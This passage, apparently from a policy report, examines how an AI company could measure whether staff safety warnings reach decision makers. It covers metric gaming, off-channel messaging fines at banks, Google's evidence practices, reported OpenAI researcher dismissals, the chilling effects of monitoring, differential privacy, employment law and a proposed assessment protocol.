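In every row, the chief executive gives a real answer to the same 12 concerns. In the last row, the transmission and response rates are both perfect, although the chief executive hears of fewer problems than before. Only the reach rate shows this, because managers can't relabel what staff report in an anonymous survey. But the reach rate doubles when staff copy the chief executive on everything, so a board can't rely on it alone.

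Relabelling also lowers the recorded voicing rate, from 60% to 40% in the third row. A board could easily mistake this drop for staff becoming afraid to speak. Staff can raise the same rate by reporting trivia. If they notice and voice another 100 minor worries, the rate rises to 80% (160 / 200), even though they have raised no additional serious concerns.

Fidelity is the easiest measure to improve while making the reporting of concerns worse. The engineer's original warning contained a failure figure, her confidence in it and a request to hold the release, and her manager's summary omitted all three. If the manager persuades her to write "Monitoring has some gaps" in the first place, the summary will match the original perfectly. If he asks her to explain the concern in person instead, there will be no written original to compare with the summary.

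### A vice-president with 2,000 messages

Suppose an AI company names a vice-president as the decision maker for releases and counts a concern as received when it arrives in his inbox. Staff start copying him on anything that might matter, and he gets 2,000 flagged messages a month. Recorded receipt is 100%, although he would need about 67 hours a month to read the messages at two minutes each.

If he can spare five hours a month, he can read 150 of the 2,000 messages, or 7.5%. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 describe something that should delay a release. If he picks messages at random, he will typically read one or two of those 20, but in about one month in five he will read none (0.925²⁰ = 0.21). Choosing by subject line would probably work better, but people who want his attention will learn to write alarming ones.

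Staff can distort the measures without being dishonest. Copying a vice-president on an email about a safety concern takes almost no effort, and if the model later causes harm, the sender can prove that he was told. If every engineer does this, the network map also looks better, because each of them is now one step from the vice-president. An analyst could count only messages addressed directly to him, but staff would soon start putting his name in the "To" field.

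### What bank archives missed

People can also distort the measures by moving conversations to channels the analytics don't cover. The largest body of evidence comes from American banks, which must keep their staff's business messages. In December 2021, JPMorgan's securities arm admitted that employees had often discussed business by text, WhatsApp and personal e-mail from at least January 2018 to November 2020, and that it had kept none of those records. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the practice was firm-wide and not hidden, and the senior supervisors responsible for enforcing the rules took part. JPMorgan paid $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the derivatives regulator (CFTC, 2021).

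Nine months later the SEC (2022) announced that 16 more firms would pay over $1.1 billion. Its investigation relied on messages from the personal devices of a sample of senior and junior bankers and traders. The firms had failed to keep the large majority of these off-channel messages. The CFTC sampled devices at US Bank and the brokerage Oppenheimer and found that everyone in the sample had broken their firm's policy, according to GRIP's *CFTC fines two firms for firm-wide use of unapproved comms*.

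The SEC eventually brought 95 such actions, with $2.3 billion in penalties. FX News Group's *CFTC imposes $30M fine on Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce* reported that the CFTC's total had reached $1.237 billion from 27 institutions.

These cases show that an official archive can miss a great deal of business communication even when the law requires a complete one. They don't establish that monitoring caused staff to use other channels. Bankers may have used WhatsApp because their clients did, and JPMorgan's staff evidently didn't feel much need to hide it. An AI company whose staff like private messaging apps could have the same gap in its records before it starts measuring communication.

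The gap can bias the transmission rate in either direction. Suppose 30 of the invented company's 60 voiced concerns reach the chief executive, a true rate of 50%, and staff raise 20 of the 60 only on private apps. If 15 of those 20 reach the chief executive, the archive contains 15 arrivals from the other 40 concerns, and the measured rate is 38%. If only 5 of the 20 do, the archive contains 25 arrivals from the same 40, and the measured rate is 63%. The first case is quite plausible, since the SEC found senior executives among those using private apps, and texting one of them may be the fastest route to the chief executive.

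Enforcement has since weakened. The SEC's last large batch appears to have been in January 2025, when 12 firms paid $63 million, according to RiskTemplate (2026). In September 2025, the CFTC fined BNY, Santander and SMBC $500,000 each, far less than the $100 million Bank of America had paid it earlier, Banking Dive reported. In April 2026, under new leadership, the SEC called its own earlier cases a "misallocation of Commission resources" that had identified no direct harm to investors (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026).

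The rules are still in force, however. The SEC has refused requests from several firms to soften their old settlements, according to Holland & Knight (2025). FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, has continued to bring recordkeeping cases, including one in which it fined Ally Invest $850,000, according to GRIP. The SEC had a proposal on its agenda for October 2026 to clarify or remove the vague "business as such" test for which messages brokers must keep, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026).

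Experts quoted in *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* (Jarvis, 2025) said the fines had improved firms' recordkeeping. If they are right, the improvement took billions of dollars in penalties, so an AI company that only asks its staff to keep safety discussions on Slack should expect less compliance.

### What Google taught its staff not to write

The courts' findings about Google concern messages that stayed on company systems but disappeared or changed their wording. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in internet search. ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts* summarises what he found about its records:

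- From 2008, Google deleted staff chats after 24 hours unless someone switched the history on. It continued to do so after it received formal notice to preserve evidence.
- A training programme called "Communicate With Care" told employees to add a lawyer to e-mails about sensitive issues, so that the company could treat them as legally privileged. Google's outside lawyers at first withheld tens of thousands of records that turned out not to be privileged.
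- Google advised staff to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance", and metaphors about war, sports or winning.

Mehta wrote that Google had "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". He imposed no sanctions, because he could rule against the company without them.

Judge James Donato was harsher in the games company Epic's case over Google's app store. He found in 2023 that Google had intended to keep the chats from being used in litigation. Epic won, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (McKeown, 2025). In a third case, on advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema said Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable" but, like Mehta, saw no need for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*.

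Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* reports that Google denies mishandling evidence and that it changed its chat policy in 2023 to preserve more messages. All three cases were about competition, so they aren't evidence that Google's AI researchers hide safety warnings. But AI companies also face lawsuits, including those over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so their lawyers have similar reasons to worry about what staff write.

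Each of Google's practices would damage a different measurement. If chats are deleted after 24 hours, an assessor who arrives a week after a release would find only the chats about it that someone had chosen to save. Privilege claims would remove the sensitive messages first, and an invited assessor has less power than a court to demand them.

If staff avoided words like "unsafe" or "catastrophic", a language model would find fewer of their concerns. Suppose it finds 90% of plainly written concerns but only 40% of those that avoid such words. If half of all concerns avoid them, the share it finds overall drops to 65%. The company would seem to have fewer concerns, but the model would still score 90% on old test messages that were plainly written.

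### Which distortions need intent

Staff can distort the measures without intending to mislead anyone. They may copy executives on messages, move to a private app for convenience, or soften a warning because a lawyer once advised them to write every e-mail as if a judge would read it. In most large companies this is ordinary caution. Some silence comes from fear instead, which has different remedies.

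It is harder to tell whether relabelling and early closure are deliberate. An honest manager may judge that "the monitor's threshold is too high" is a technical question rather than a safety concern. A compliance officer with a 30-day target may close a file on day 29 simply to meet the target. Relabelling would look more deliberate if it mostly affected serious concerns, or if it became common in the month the company introduced the measure.

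Executives who arrange not to receive messages they would have to answer usually know what they are doing. But this can also happen innocently, when an assistant filters the inbox to save time without knowing that certain messages start a deadline for responding.

In the Google cases, employees who followed their training may have thought they were being prudent, while Donato found intent on the company's part. In *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations*, Ben Edelman, a critic of Google, traces the policy to a 2008 memo in which Kent Walker, a senior Google lawyer, warned staff about putting frank ideas in writing and announced that some chats would be kept for less time. An assessor therefore learns little about intent by asking staff why they write as they do, and it is more useful to ask for the guidance they received.

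Intent matters when choosing a remedy. Discipline may stop a manager who buries warnings, but it would make cautious staff more cautious. For them, the company could change its guidance to ask that they write down safety concerns plainly, including any figures and what they want done, though its lawyers may well object.

### Checks and their weaknesses

The assessor can draw concerns at random and trace each one by hand, without relying on the dashboard's counts. The sample has to include items filed as technical questions, to catch relabelling, and closed files, to catch early closure. If managers closed 20% of files too early, a sample of 20 would contain at least one such file 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰), but if they closed 5% too early, it would contain one only 64% of the time. Sampling cannot find concerns that were never recorded. Regulators partly got round this by examining personal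 phones, but an AI company's assessor would rarely have the right to do so, and it would be very intrusive.

An assessor can compare the message archive with staff interviews. If staff describe 60 concerns they raised last year and the archive contains 40, the other 20 may have gone by private app, by phone or in person, and the assessor can ask which. This is the best check on managers who discourage written warnings, since staff usually remember being told to "come and talk instead". However, it relies on staff remembering accurately and answering candidly. People who broke the company's messaging policy may not admit it, and a manager can tell staff what to say.

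**Logging what the decision maker read and replied.** A log of opened messages would have shown that the vice-president opened only 7.5% of his 2,000 messages. But once he knows about the log, he can open them all in a minute without reading them. Requiring a reply is better, but he can send "Thanks, noted" to everyone. A short restatement of the problem in his own words is harder to fake, unless he has an AI assistant write it. The log also gives executives another reason to avoid receiving messages at all. To prevent this, the company can name the recipient for each type of decision in advance and treat a concern as received after, say, two working days, whether or not the recipient has opened it. This would make the recipient responsible for reading the concern, but it wouldn't prove that he had read it.

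If the assessor counts arrivals one quarter, reading times the next and stock replies after that, without announcing the order, people will find it harder to game any of these indicators. But the company can then no longer compare its results with last year's, which is one of the more reliable uses of these measures. People can also distort a new indicator in new ways. For example, the SEC now plays down its total number of cases and emphasises that about two-thirds of its standalone actions charged at least one individual. Its staff could raise that share by adding a junior employee to each case.

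**Keeping the measures out of pay and ranking.** A manager whose bonus depends on the transmission rate has the strongest reason to relabel concerns. SEC chairman Paul Atkins made a similar point about his agency when he said "You get what you measure," as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). If the SEC rewarded staff only for bringing cases, he argued, it would discourage them from dropping weak ones. He was also defending a policy change that critics could call lenient, but his argument still holds.

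Even if pay did not depend on the measures, managers would still be under pressure to look good to the board, and the company to look good to auditors and courts. If the results had no consequences, managers might ignore them. A reasonable compromise is to reward managers for fixing the faults that an assessment finds rather than for the rates themselves, although a manager could then earn credit by leaving easy faults for the assessor to find.

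## Privacy and the effect of monitoring on willingness to speak

A company that can search its messages for safety concerns can use almost the same access to identify people who talk to journalists, as OpenAI reportedly already does. Staff know this is possible, and some will write less because of it.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's security staff had a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents and employees' Slack messages and e-mails. When an article about the company's internal affairs appeared, they gave the tool the text, and it searched for files and channels containing the same information and showed who had access to them. The report relied on one person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether the tool has caught anyone.

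A list of who could open a leaked document is weak evidence against any one person on it. If 200 employees had access and one leaked it, the other 199 are innocent. But all 200 might be questioned, and an engineer who has criticised the company may expect to be questioned first.

An assessor could trace a warning with nearly the same tool, by entering the engineer's message about the monitor instead of a news article and searching for everyone who had received it. Employees would not be able to tell which of the two searches someone had run.

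### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) carried a company statement saying they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Associated Press reported that the company later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also said that each had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A research leader wrote in a memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

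The researchers describe it differently. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's e-mail.

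OpenAI's investigation seems to have started with a September article in The Information, which said that the design of the company's Astra model made the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that security staff called the three researchers into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI suspected that information had reached Ryan Greenblatt, formerly chief scientist of Redwood Research, through disappearing Signal messages, and that he had passed it to The Information. Greenblatt denies receiving the information or passing it on, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI*. The three researchers also deny being the source.

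No published report appears to link the leak-search tool to these dismissals, and the reported evidence is about phones, Signal chats and an inbox. Readers might suspect a connection because the tool is meant to trace news articles and the investigation began with one.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping its model designs secret and hasn't published the evidence, while the researchers naturally want to clear their names. The voicing rate depends less on who is right than on what the remaining staff believe. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, because nobody knows whether conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal. Three people with a grievance are not a good source on how many of their former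 colleagues are afraid. But even if every dismissal was justified, staff who don't know what could get them dismissed would plausibly say much less than the rules allow.

Only weeks earlier, on 11 September, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

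Wang's case also shows how an access log can be misleading. According to the letter, the company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared among her own. She accidentally clicked on a sensitive one and told the executive within minutes. If this account is correct, an access log would show the click but not that it was accidental.

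If staff think the employer may ask to see the private apps on their personal phones too, their safest course is to talk in person or not at all. Even a cooperative employee would then have nothing to show the assessor later.

### The chief executive who looked for a whistleblower

In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of the British bank Barclays, tried to identify a whistleblower. In June the bank had received anonymous letters about a senior employee it had recently hired, including concerns about Staley's own part in the hiring. Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written them, but the search stopped after colleagues told him it was inappropriate. In July he mistakenly came to believe that he now had clearance, and the team tried again with help from an American law enforcement agency but never identified the writer.

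In May 2018, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined Staley a total of £642,430. They concluded that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, because he had a conflict of interest and should have stayed out of the matter. He remained chief executive until 2021.

Barclays had a whistleblowing policy and staff who knew enough to object, but neither prevented the second search. OpenAI's policy also forbids attempts to unmask anonymous reporters. That rule is useful, but the Barclays case suggests it is weakest when the person who wants the name runs the company. The letters also gave Barclays' security team few clues about who wrote them. But an executive with a searchable archive could have a language model compare the wording of an anonymous report with everything staff have written on Slack.

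### How much does monitoring silence people?

No study seems to have directly measured whether analysing messages makes employees less likely to raise safety concerns. The closest large body of research is on electronic monitoring of work, such as software that records keystrokes, calls or screens.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples with about 23,000 people. Monitoring had essentially no correlation with performance (−0.01) and a small one with stress (0.11). Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples and got almost the same results. They also linked monitoring to slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and slightly more counterproductive behaviour at work (0.09), such as breaking rules.

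None of those outcomes is speaking up, so applying these results to safety concerns takes some guesswork. If monitoring had an effect of the same size on speaking up (a correlation of −0.10, with equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored staff), the share of staff who speak up would fall from 60% to about 50%. The real effect could easily be larger, because raising a safety concern is riskier than working under keystroke monitoring. It could also be smaller if the company analyses messages only in aggregate and staff believe it.

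Surveys of how employees feel also don't establish whether monitoring makes them less willing to speak. Fast Company's *Your boss’s AI may already be reading your Slack messages* cites a 2023 survey in which over 56% of employees said being watched made them anxious and 43% called it a violation of trust. Anxious people may still report a dangerous model, perhaps more carefully.

A factory experiment gives better evidence that people change what they let managers see. For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein of Harvard Business School studied a large mobile-phone factory in China. Researchers working undercover on the production lines found that workers hid faster methods whenever managers came near, partly because explaining them was more trouble than it was worth. Bernstein then had curtains put around four of the factory's 32 lines, chosen at random, and output on those lines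 rose by 10% to 15% over the following months. An engineer with a half-formed suspicion about a model may also keep it from managers to avoid having to explain it. But Bernstein measured production rather than warnings, only four lines had curtains, and being seen by a manager on a factory floor is quite different from having software read your messages.

Studies of government surveillance come closer to self-censorship, though they take us further from the workplace:

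- Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016), in *Under Surveillance*, reminded some of 255 participants that the government might monitor their activity online, then asked whether they would comment on a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder did not silence everyone. It mainly affected people who thought surveillance was justified, who became less willing to speak when they believed most others disagreed with them.
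- Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance appeared. Views dropped abruptly by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the analysis. There was no randomisation, and other news may have contributed.

Stoycheff's result is more worrying for an AI company than Penney's, because many of the company's staff probably agree that it should guard its secrets closely, and an engineer who doubts a popular release is in the minority. However, Stoycheff measured what people said they would do about a political post, and Penney measured reading about terrorism. Neither measured whether people report a danger to someone who could stop it, so this evidence does not justify subtracting 20% or 30% from the rate at which a company's staff voice concerns.

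Monitoring might even encourage some people to speak. If the company keeps every message, an engineer can later prove that she gave a warning, and she may value that protection more than her privacy. The effect probably depends on whether staff are more afraid of being blamed for staying silent or punished for speaking up. A company could learn which fear is more common by introducing message analysis in randomly chosen teams first and comparing anonymous survey results across teams. Word would spread to the other teams, though, which could skew the comparison.

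### A dashboard that improves as people fall silent

In the invented company, staff notice 100 concerns a year and voice 60, of which 30 reach the chief executive. Suppose the company then starts analysing messages and everybody knows it. The next year staff again notice 100 concerns, but they voice only 30, and 20 of those reach the chief executive.

| | Before monitoring | Under monitoring |
|---|---|---|
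| Noticed | 100 | 100 |
| Voiced | 60 | 30 |
| Received | 30 | 20 |
| Transmission rate | 50% | 67% |
| Reach rate | 30% | 20% |

A dashboard built from messages leaves out unvoiced concerns, so it would show the transmission rate rising but not the reach rate falling. The board might then congratulate the managers and extend the monitoring, even though the chief executive now learns of ten fewer dangers a year.

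The managers may not have changed anything. Suppose that 24 of the original 60 concerns were firm, meaning the writer had test results, and 36 were tentative. Suppose also that in both years managers passed on three-quarters of the firm concerns and a third of the tentative ones.

| | Voiced before | Received before | Voiced under monitoring | Received under monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 24 | 18 | 24 | 18 |
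| Tentative | 36 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

Here the transmission rate rises only because staff stop mentioning concerns they can't yet prove. All ten lost warnings were tentative. Decision makers may most need to hear tentative warnings early, since they could order tests to confirm them or rule them out. The OpenAI testers who found GPT-4o slightly off had this kind of concern.

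Halving the number of voiced concerns is a deliberately severe assumption. It corresponds to a correlation of about −0.30, three times the size of the typical effects in the two meta-analyses. With the milder fall, from 60 voiced concerns to 50, transmission has to rise only from 50% to 60% to keep the reach rate at 30%. If the analysis reveals warnings that stopped at team leads, and 80% of voiced concerns then reach decision makers, the reach rate rises to 40% and the monitoring has helped. If voiced concerns fall to 30, all of them would have to reach decision makers to keep the rate at 30%. So whether message analysis does more good than harm depends largely on the size of the chilling effect, which nobody knows.

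If the number of voiced concerns halved after a company announced monitoring, its board might conclude that the models had become safer, even if monitoring had instead made people less willing to speak. An anonymous survey can distinguish these explanations by measuring the share of people with a serious concern who told nobody. If each person had one concern and the number of concerns stayed the same, that share would rise from 40% to 70% in this example. The company has to run the survey before announcing the monitoring to have a baseline.

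### Safeguards and how they fail

The simplest precaution is to analyse only metadata. This keeps the analyst from seeing jokes, medical news and complaints about the boss, but metadata can still be very revealing. Jonathan Mayer and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, collected call and text records from more than 800 volunteers and could infer things such as one person's heart condition from the numbers they had called. Inside a company, a single e-mail to the compliance office in the week before an article appears could put someone under suspicion. Replacing names with numbers doesn't help much if only one person reports to the safety lead and writes to the board committee every month. An assessor who analyses only metadata also can't calculate any of the four rates.

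Another common rule is to publish no result for a group below some minimum size, such as ten people. However, readers can sometimes work out the withheld result by subtraction. Suppose a department of 30 has teams of 14, 12 and 4, and the survey report withholds the result for the smallest. If the report shows that nine people in the department are afraid to raise concerns, including five in the first team and one in the second, anyone can work out that the other three are in the team of four. To prevent this, the report would have to withhold a second team's result. The rule also fails when everyone gives the same answer. If all ten members of a team say they are afraid, their manager knows what each of them said. Safety teams are often small, so a strict minimum may also hide the results the assessor most wants to see.

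Differential privacy deals with subtraction by adding random noise to each published figure. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of records that differ by one person. A procedure $M$ is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

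A smaller ε gives more privacy because the result depends less on any one person. At ε = 0.5, no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with the engineer's record as without it ($e^{0.5} = 1.65$). If her manager thought there was a 50% chance that she had raised a concern, the published figure could raise his estimate to at most 62% (1.65 / 2.65).

For a count to which each person adds at most one, such as the number of employees who raised a concern, the analyst can add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero, and its standard deviation is

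$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon} = \frac{1.414}{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

The noise is the same size however large the true count is.

| | True count | Where the published figure falls 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One team | 3 | −3 to 9 |
| Whole company | 240 | 234 to 246 |

The company total is nearly as useful as before, but the team figure is almost worthless. The method is designed this way because a precise count for a small team would reveal too much about its members. A board can see whether far fewer people raised concerns than last year, but not whether one safety team has stopped raising them.

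It is easy to overlook the condition that each person can change the count by at most one. If the analyst counts concerns instead of people, and one engineer could contribute up to ten, the noise has to be ten times larger, with a standard deviation of about 28. Repeated publication also weakens the guarantee. Twelve monthly figures at ε = 0.5 could add up to ε = 6 for someone who might appear in all of them, which would allow a ratio of about 400 instead of 1.65, so an annual figure protects people much better than a monthly dashboard. The analyst still sees the true count, which is needed to produce the noisy one.

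That is one reason to give the data to an outside holder, such as an audit firm or a university, which would return only totals to the company. Staff may trust an outsider more than their own security department, but the outsider depends on the company for access and usually for payment, and a court could order it to hand over what it has. AI companies would also hesitate to send internal messages elsewhere, given how seriously OpenAI treated the suspicion that three employees had shared sensitive information. The main weakness is that the company still has the original archive, so even if the outside holder keeps the results of its own analysis secret, the security team can run a different search on the same messages.

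A ban on using staff messages for discipline directly addresses the fear of being punished for them, if it covers the company's archive as well as the assessor's copy. A company would almost certainly want an exception for leaks. But to a worried engineer, being suspected of a leak is the main danger, so a ban with that exception may reassure her very little. A narrower promise could be more credible. For example, the company could log every search of staff messages, including who ran it and why, and let someone outside the security team review the log. Staff would still have to trust that no one could run a search without it being logged.

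### What the law allows

American employers are largely free to read messages on their own systems. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts interception and unauthorised access to stored messages, but it has exceptions for consent and for the system's provider. Most companies get consent through a policy that staff accept when they join. Personal accounts and phones have more protection. Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally bars employers from asking to see employees' personal messages unless they reasonably believe the messages are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. A leak inquiry might well fit that exception.

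The National Labor Relations Act also protects employees who jointly raise concerns about their working conditions, with or without a union. Employers may not spy on them for doing so or create the impression of spying. The act excludes supervisors, and it is uncertain how far it covers warnings about harm to the public rather than to staff. In 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, proposed a stricter approach to electronic monitoring, but her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

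European rules are stricter. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers both metadata and text when they can be linked to a person. Consent is rarely a valid legal basis at work because employees can't freely refuse, so a company normally has to show that its interest in the analysis outweighs the intrusion. It must also state its purpose in advance and generally may not reuse the data for an incompatible one. A company that collected messages to check whether warnings reach the board would therefore struggle to justify searching them for leakers. In Germany, an elected works council also has a say over technology that can monitor staff.

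In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had dismissed an engineer after reading private messages on a Yahoo Messenger account he had set up for work. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Romanian courts hadn't properly protected his privacy, partly because they hadn't established whether the company had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. A company could not use software to judge from recorded meetings whether an engineer sounds frightened. According to the European Commission's guidelines, analysing the sentiment of written text falls outside the ban, so the ban probably doesn't apply to a classifier that looks for safety concerns in chat.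 Such a classifier may still count as high-risk under the act if the company uses it to monitor or evaluate individual workers.

The strictest confidentiality rules protect people who use formal channels. Under the EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers, only the authorised staff who handle a report may learn the reporter's identity, or anything from which others could deduce it, unless the reporter explicitly agrees or the law requires disclosure. Such information can include metadata. A network map that includes the reporting office's mailbox could reveal who has written to it, so it is safer to remove that mailbox, and the web form's access logs, before the analysis starts.

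## Running an assessment in an AI company

Nobody appears to have run a full assessment of how staff safety concerns travel inside an AI company. The design below combines methods that people have used on banks, hotlines and workplace injuries. It is a proposal, not a tested protocol, and the first company to try it would probably find faults in it. The assessor would work in this order:

1. Name the types of decision to study, and who makes each one.
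2. Draw a sample of past release and training decisions, and look for the concerns staff had about each.
3. Interview the people who raised those concerns, then the people who decided.
4. Survey everyone involved about concerns they told nobody.
5. Check the routes with aggregated metadata.
6. Read messages only if the writer agrees, or inside a narrowly defined case.

Staff can refuse an interview or ignore a survey, but they can't opt out of metadata analysis. Interviews and surveys should therefore come before anything that makes staff feel watched. This order also leaves the assessor less to read, because by the last step they know which few conversations matter.

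### Terms to settle first

Charnock and colleagues recommend that a company and its evaluators agree in advance on access, information handling, independence and legal protection. One option they discuss is a safe harbour, a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope.

The staff who talk to the assessor need a similar promise. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, by his account over how he communicated with METR, so staff will want to know exactly what they may say. A short letter from the chief executive that names the assessor and lists the topics they can discuss without permission would help them more than a general assurance that the company welcomes openness.

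The assessor shouldn't promise interviewees more secrecy than the law allows. Charnock and colleagues mention a US federal court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A court could demand interview notes too, so it is safer to tell interviewees this at the start and to write down as few names as possible.

### From decisions back to concerns

For each type of decision, the assessor asks who could have stopped the work and then checks who approved it. The organisation chart isn't enough to establish this, as the reports about who made security decisions at OpenAI suggest. If three executives each say that one of the others decided, that is already a finding worth reporting.

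The assessors then list every relevant decision from the past six months, such as releases, large training runs and grants of wider access to internal systems. The company's own list may leave out decisions made by default. For example, letting a training run continue after a bad test result belongs on the list, because somebody could have stopped it. The assessors will find some of these default decisions by checking computing bookings, launch dates and permission changes.

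Suppose the list has 60 decisions. The assessor, not the company, draws 12 of them at random. If the draw misses a major release, the assessor can add it but should report it separately, since it wasn't drawn at random.

The assessment starts from a random sample of decisions because the sample includes decisions after which nothing went wrong, and because each decision has a date by which a warning had to arrive. An assessor who starts from known concerns will mostly find those that were well documented. One who starts from disasters will hear a lot of hindsight, because after an incident many people remember having had doubts.

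This approach misses concerns that don't belong to any one decision, such as worry about a slow decline in security. A list of serious faults the company fixed during the year would catch some of these concerns.

For each of the 12 decisions, the assessor reads the test reports, the approval file, the issue tracker and any hotline files, and lists the concerns in them. If five people reported the same fault, it counts as one concern.

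### Interviews, then a survey

The assessor should first ask the people who raised concerns what they noticed, whom they told, when, and what they wanted done. The assessor should then ask the decision makers to list, without hints, every concern they had heard before the decision, and to explain each in their own words. If the assessor opens with "Did you know the monitor missed four attacks in ten?", an executive can simply say yes, and may also guess who raised the concern.

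If the assessor invites only people who raised concerns to interviews, anyone who can see the meeting calendar can identify them. The assessor can avoid this by inviting everyone on a small team, or a random selection from a large one. Six interviews for each of 12 decisions would make 72 interviews. At three hours each, including preparation and notes, they would take 216 hours, or five to six weeks of work for one person.

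The survey then goes to everyone who worked on the same 12 decisions. By this point the assessor knows how staff describe such problems, so the questions can use their words. It should also go out before anyone announces an analysis of messages, which could make people less candid. It needs only four questions:

- Before this decision, did you notice a problem that could cause serious harm and that someone senior should have decided about?
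- What was the problem, in one sentence and without names?
- Did you tell anyone at work?
- As far as you know, did the decision maker hear of it?

The assessor can use answers to the second question to match concerns in the survey with those in the files. These answers are also the riskiest, because a description of a fault can identify the writer if only two people knew about the fault. Someone outside the company should therefore keep the raw answers and report only counts.

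Missing responses can make a survey's result very inaccurate. Suppose 60% of staff respond, and 40% of the respondents who noticed a concern told nobody. If the other staff noticed concerns equally often, the true share who told nobody could be anywhere from 24%, if every non-respondent who noticed a concern told someone, to 64%, if none of them did.

### Metadata and messages

Metadata comes late because it yields none of the four rates, so the assessment can go ahead even if staff or the law prevent its use. The assessor uses it mainly to find teams that the earlier steps may have missed. If a testing team appears nowhere in the files, mentions no concerns in the survey and hasn't written to the safety lead for three months, the assessor should hold a few more interviews there. Company-wide or team-level results are enough for this, with the usual protections for small groups.

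The simplest way to see a message is to ask the person who wrote it for a copy. An engineer can show the assessor her original warning and the date she sent it, which is enough to compare it with the version the executive received. The assessor, rather than the engineer's manager, should make the request, and shouldn't tell the company who refused. The engineer's agreement doesn't cover the colleagues who replied to her, so the assessor needs their permission to use their replies.

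Sometimes that won't settle the matter, for example if an executive says a warning never arrived and its author says it did. The assessor can then define a case in writing. It might cover messages in the release channel from 1 to 10 March, only to establish whether the safety lead saw the monitor's results before the release. A board committee, or someone else outside management, approves the case. If the assessor learns who talked to a journalist, they leave that out of the report and don't tell the security team.

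Charnock and colleagues list messaging channels such as Slack, along with interviews, questionnaires and meetings, as possible sources for evaluators, despite the risk that staff will censor themselves or talk elsewhere. Staff have much more reason to do either if evaluators can read everything on Slack for months than if they read ten days of one channel after the event.

### How much 28 out of 40 can establish

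Suppose the file review finds 40 concerns about the 12 decisions, and the interviews establish that 28 of them reached the decision maker in time. The transmission rate for these concerns is 70%. But the assessor drew only 12 of 60 decisions, and another draw would have produced a different figure. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, gives a range of plausible true rates:

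$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate (0.7), $n$ is the number of concerns (40), and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 55% to 82%. The formula also works when the observed rate is 0% or 100%, where the simplest textbook method fails. If all 40 concerns had arrived, the textbook method would give a range of 100% to 100%, but Wilson's would give 91% to 100%.

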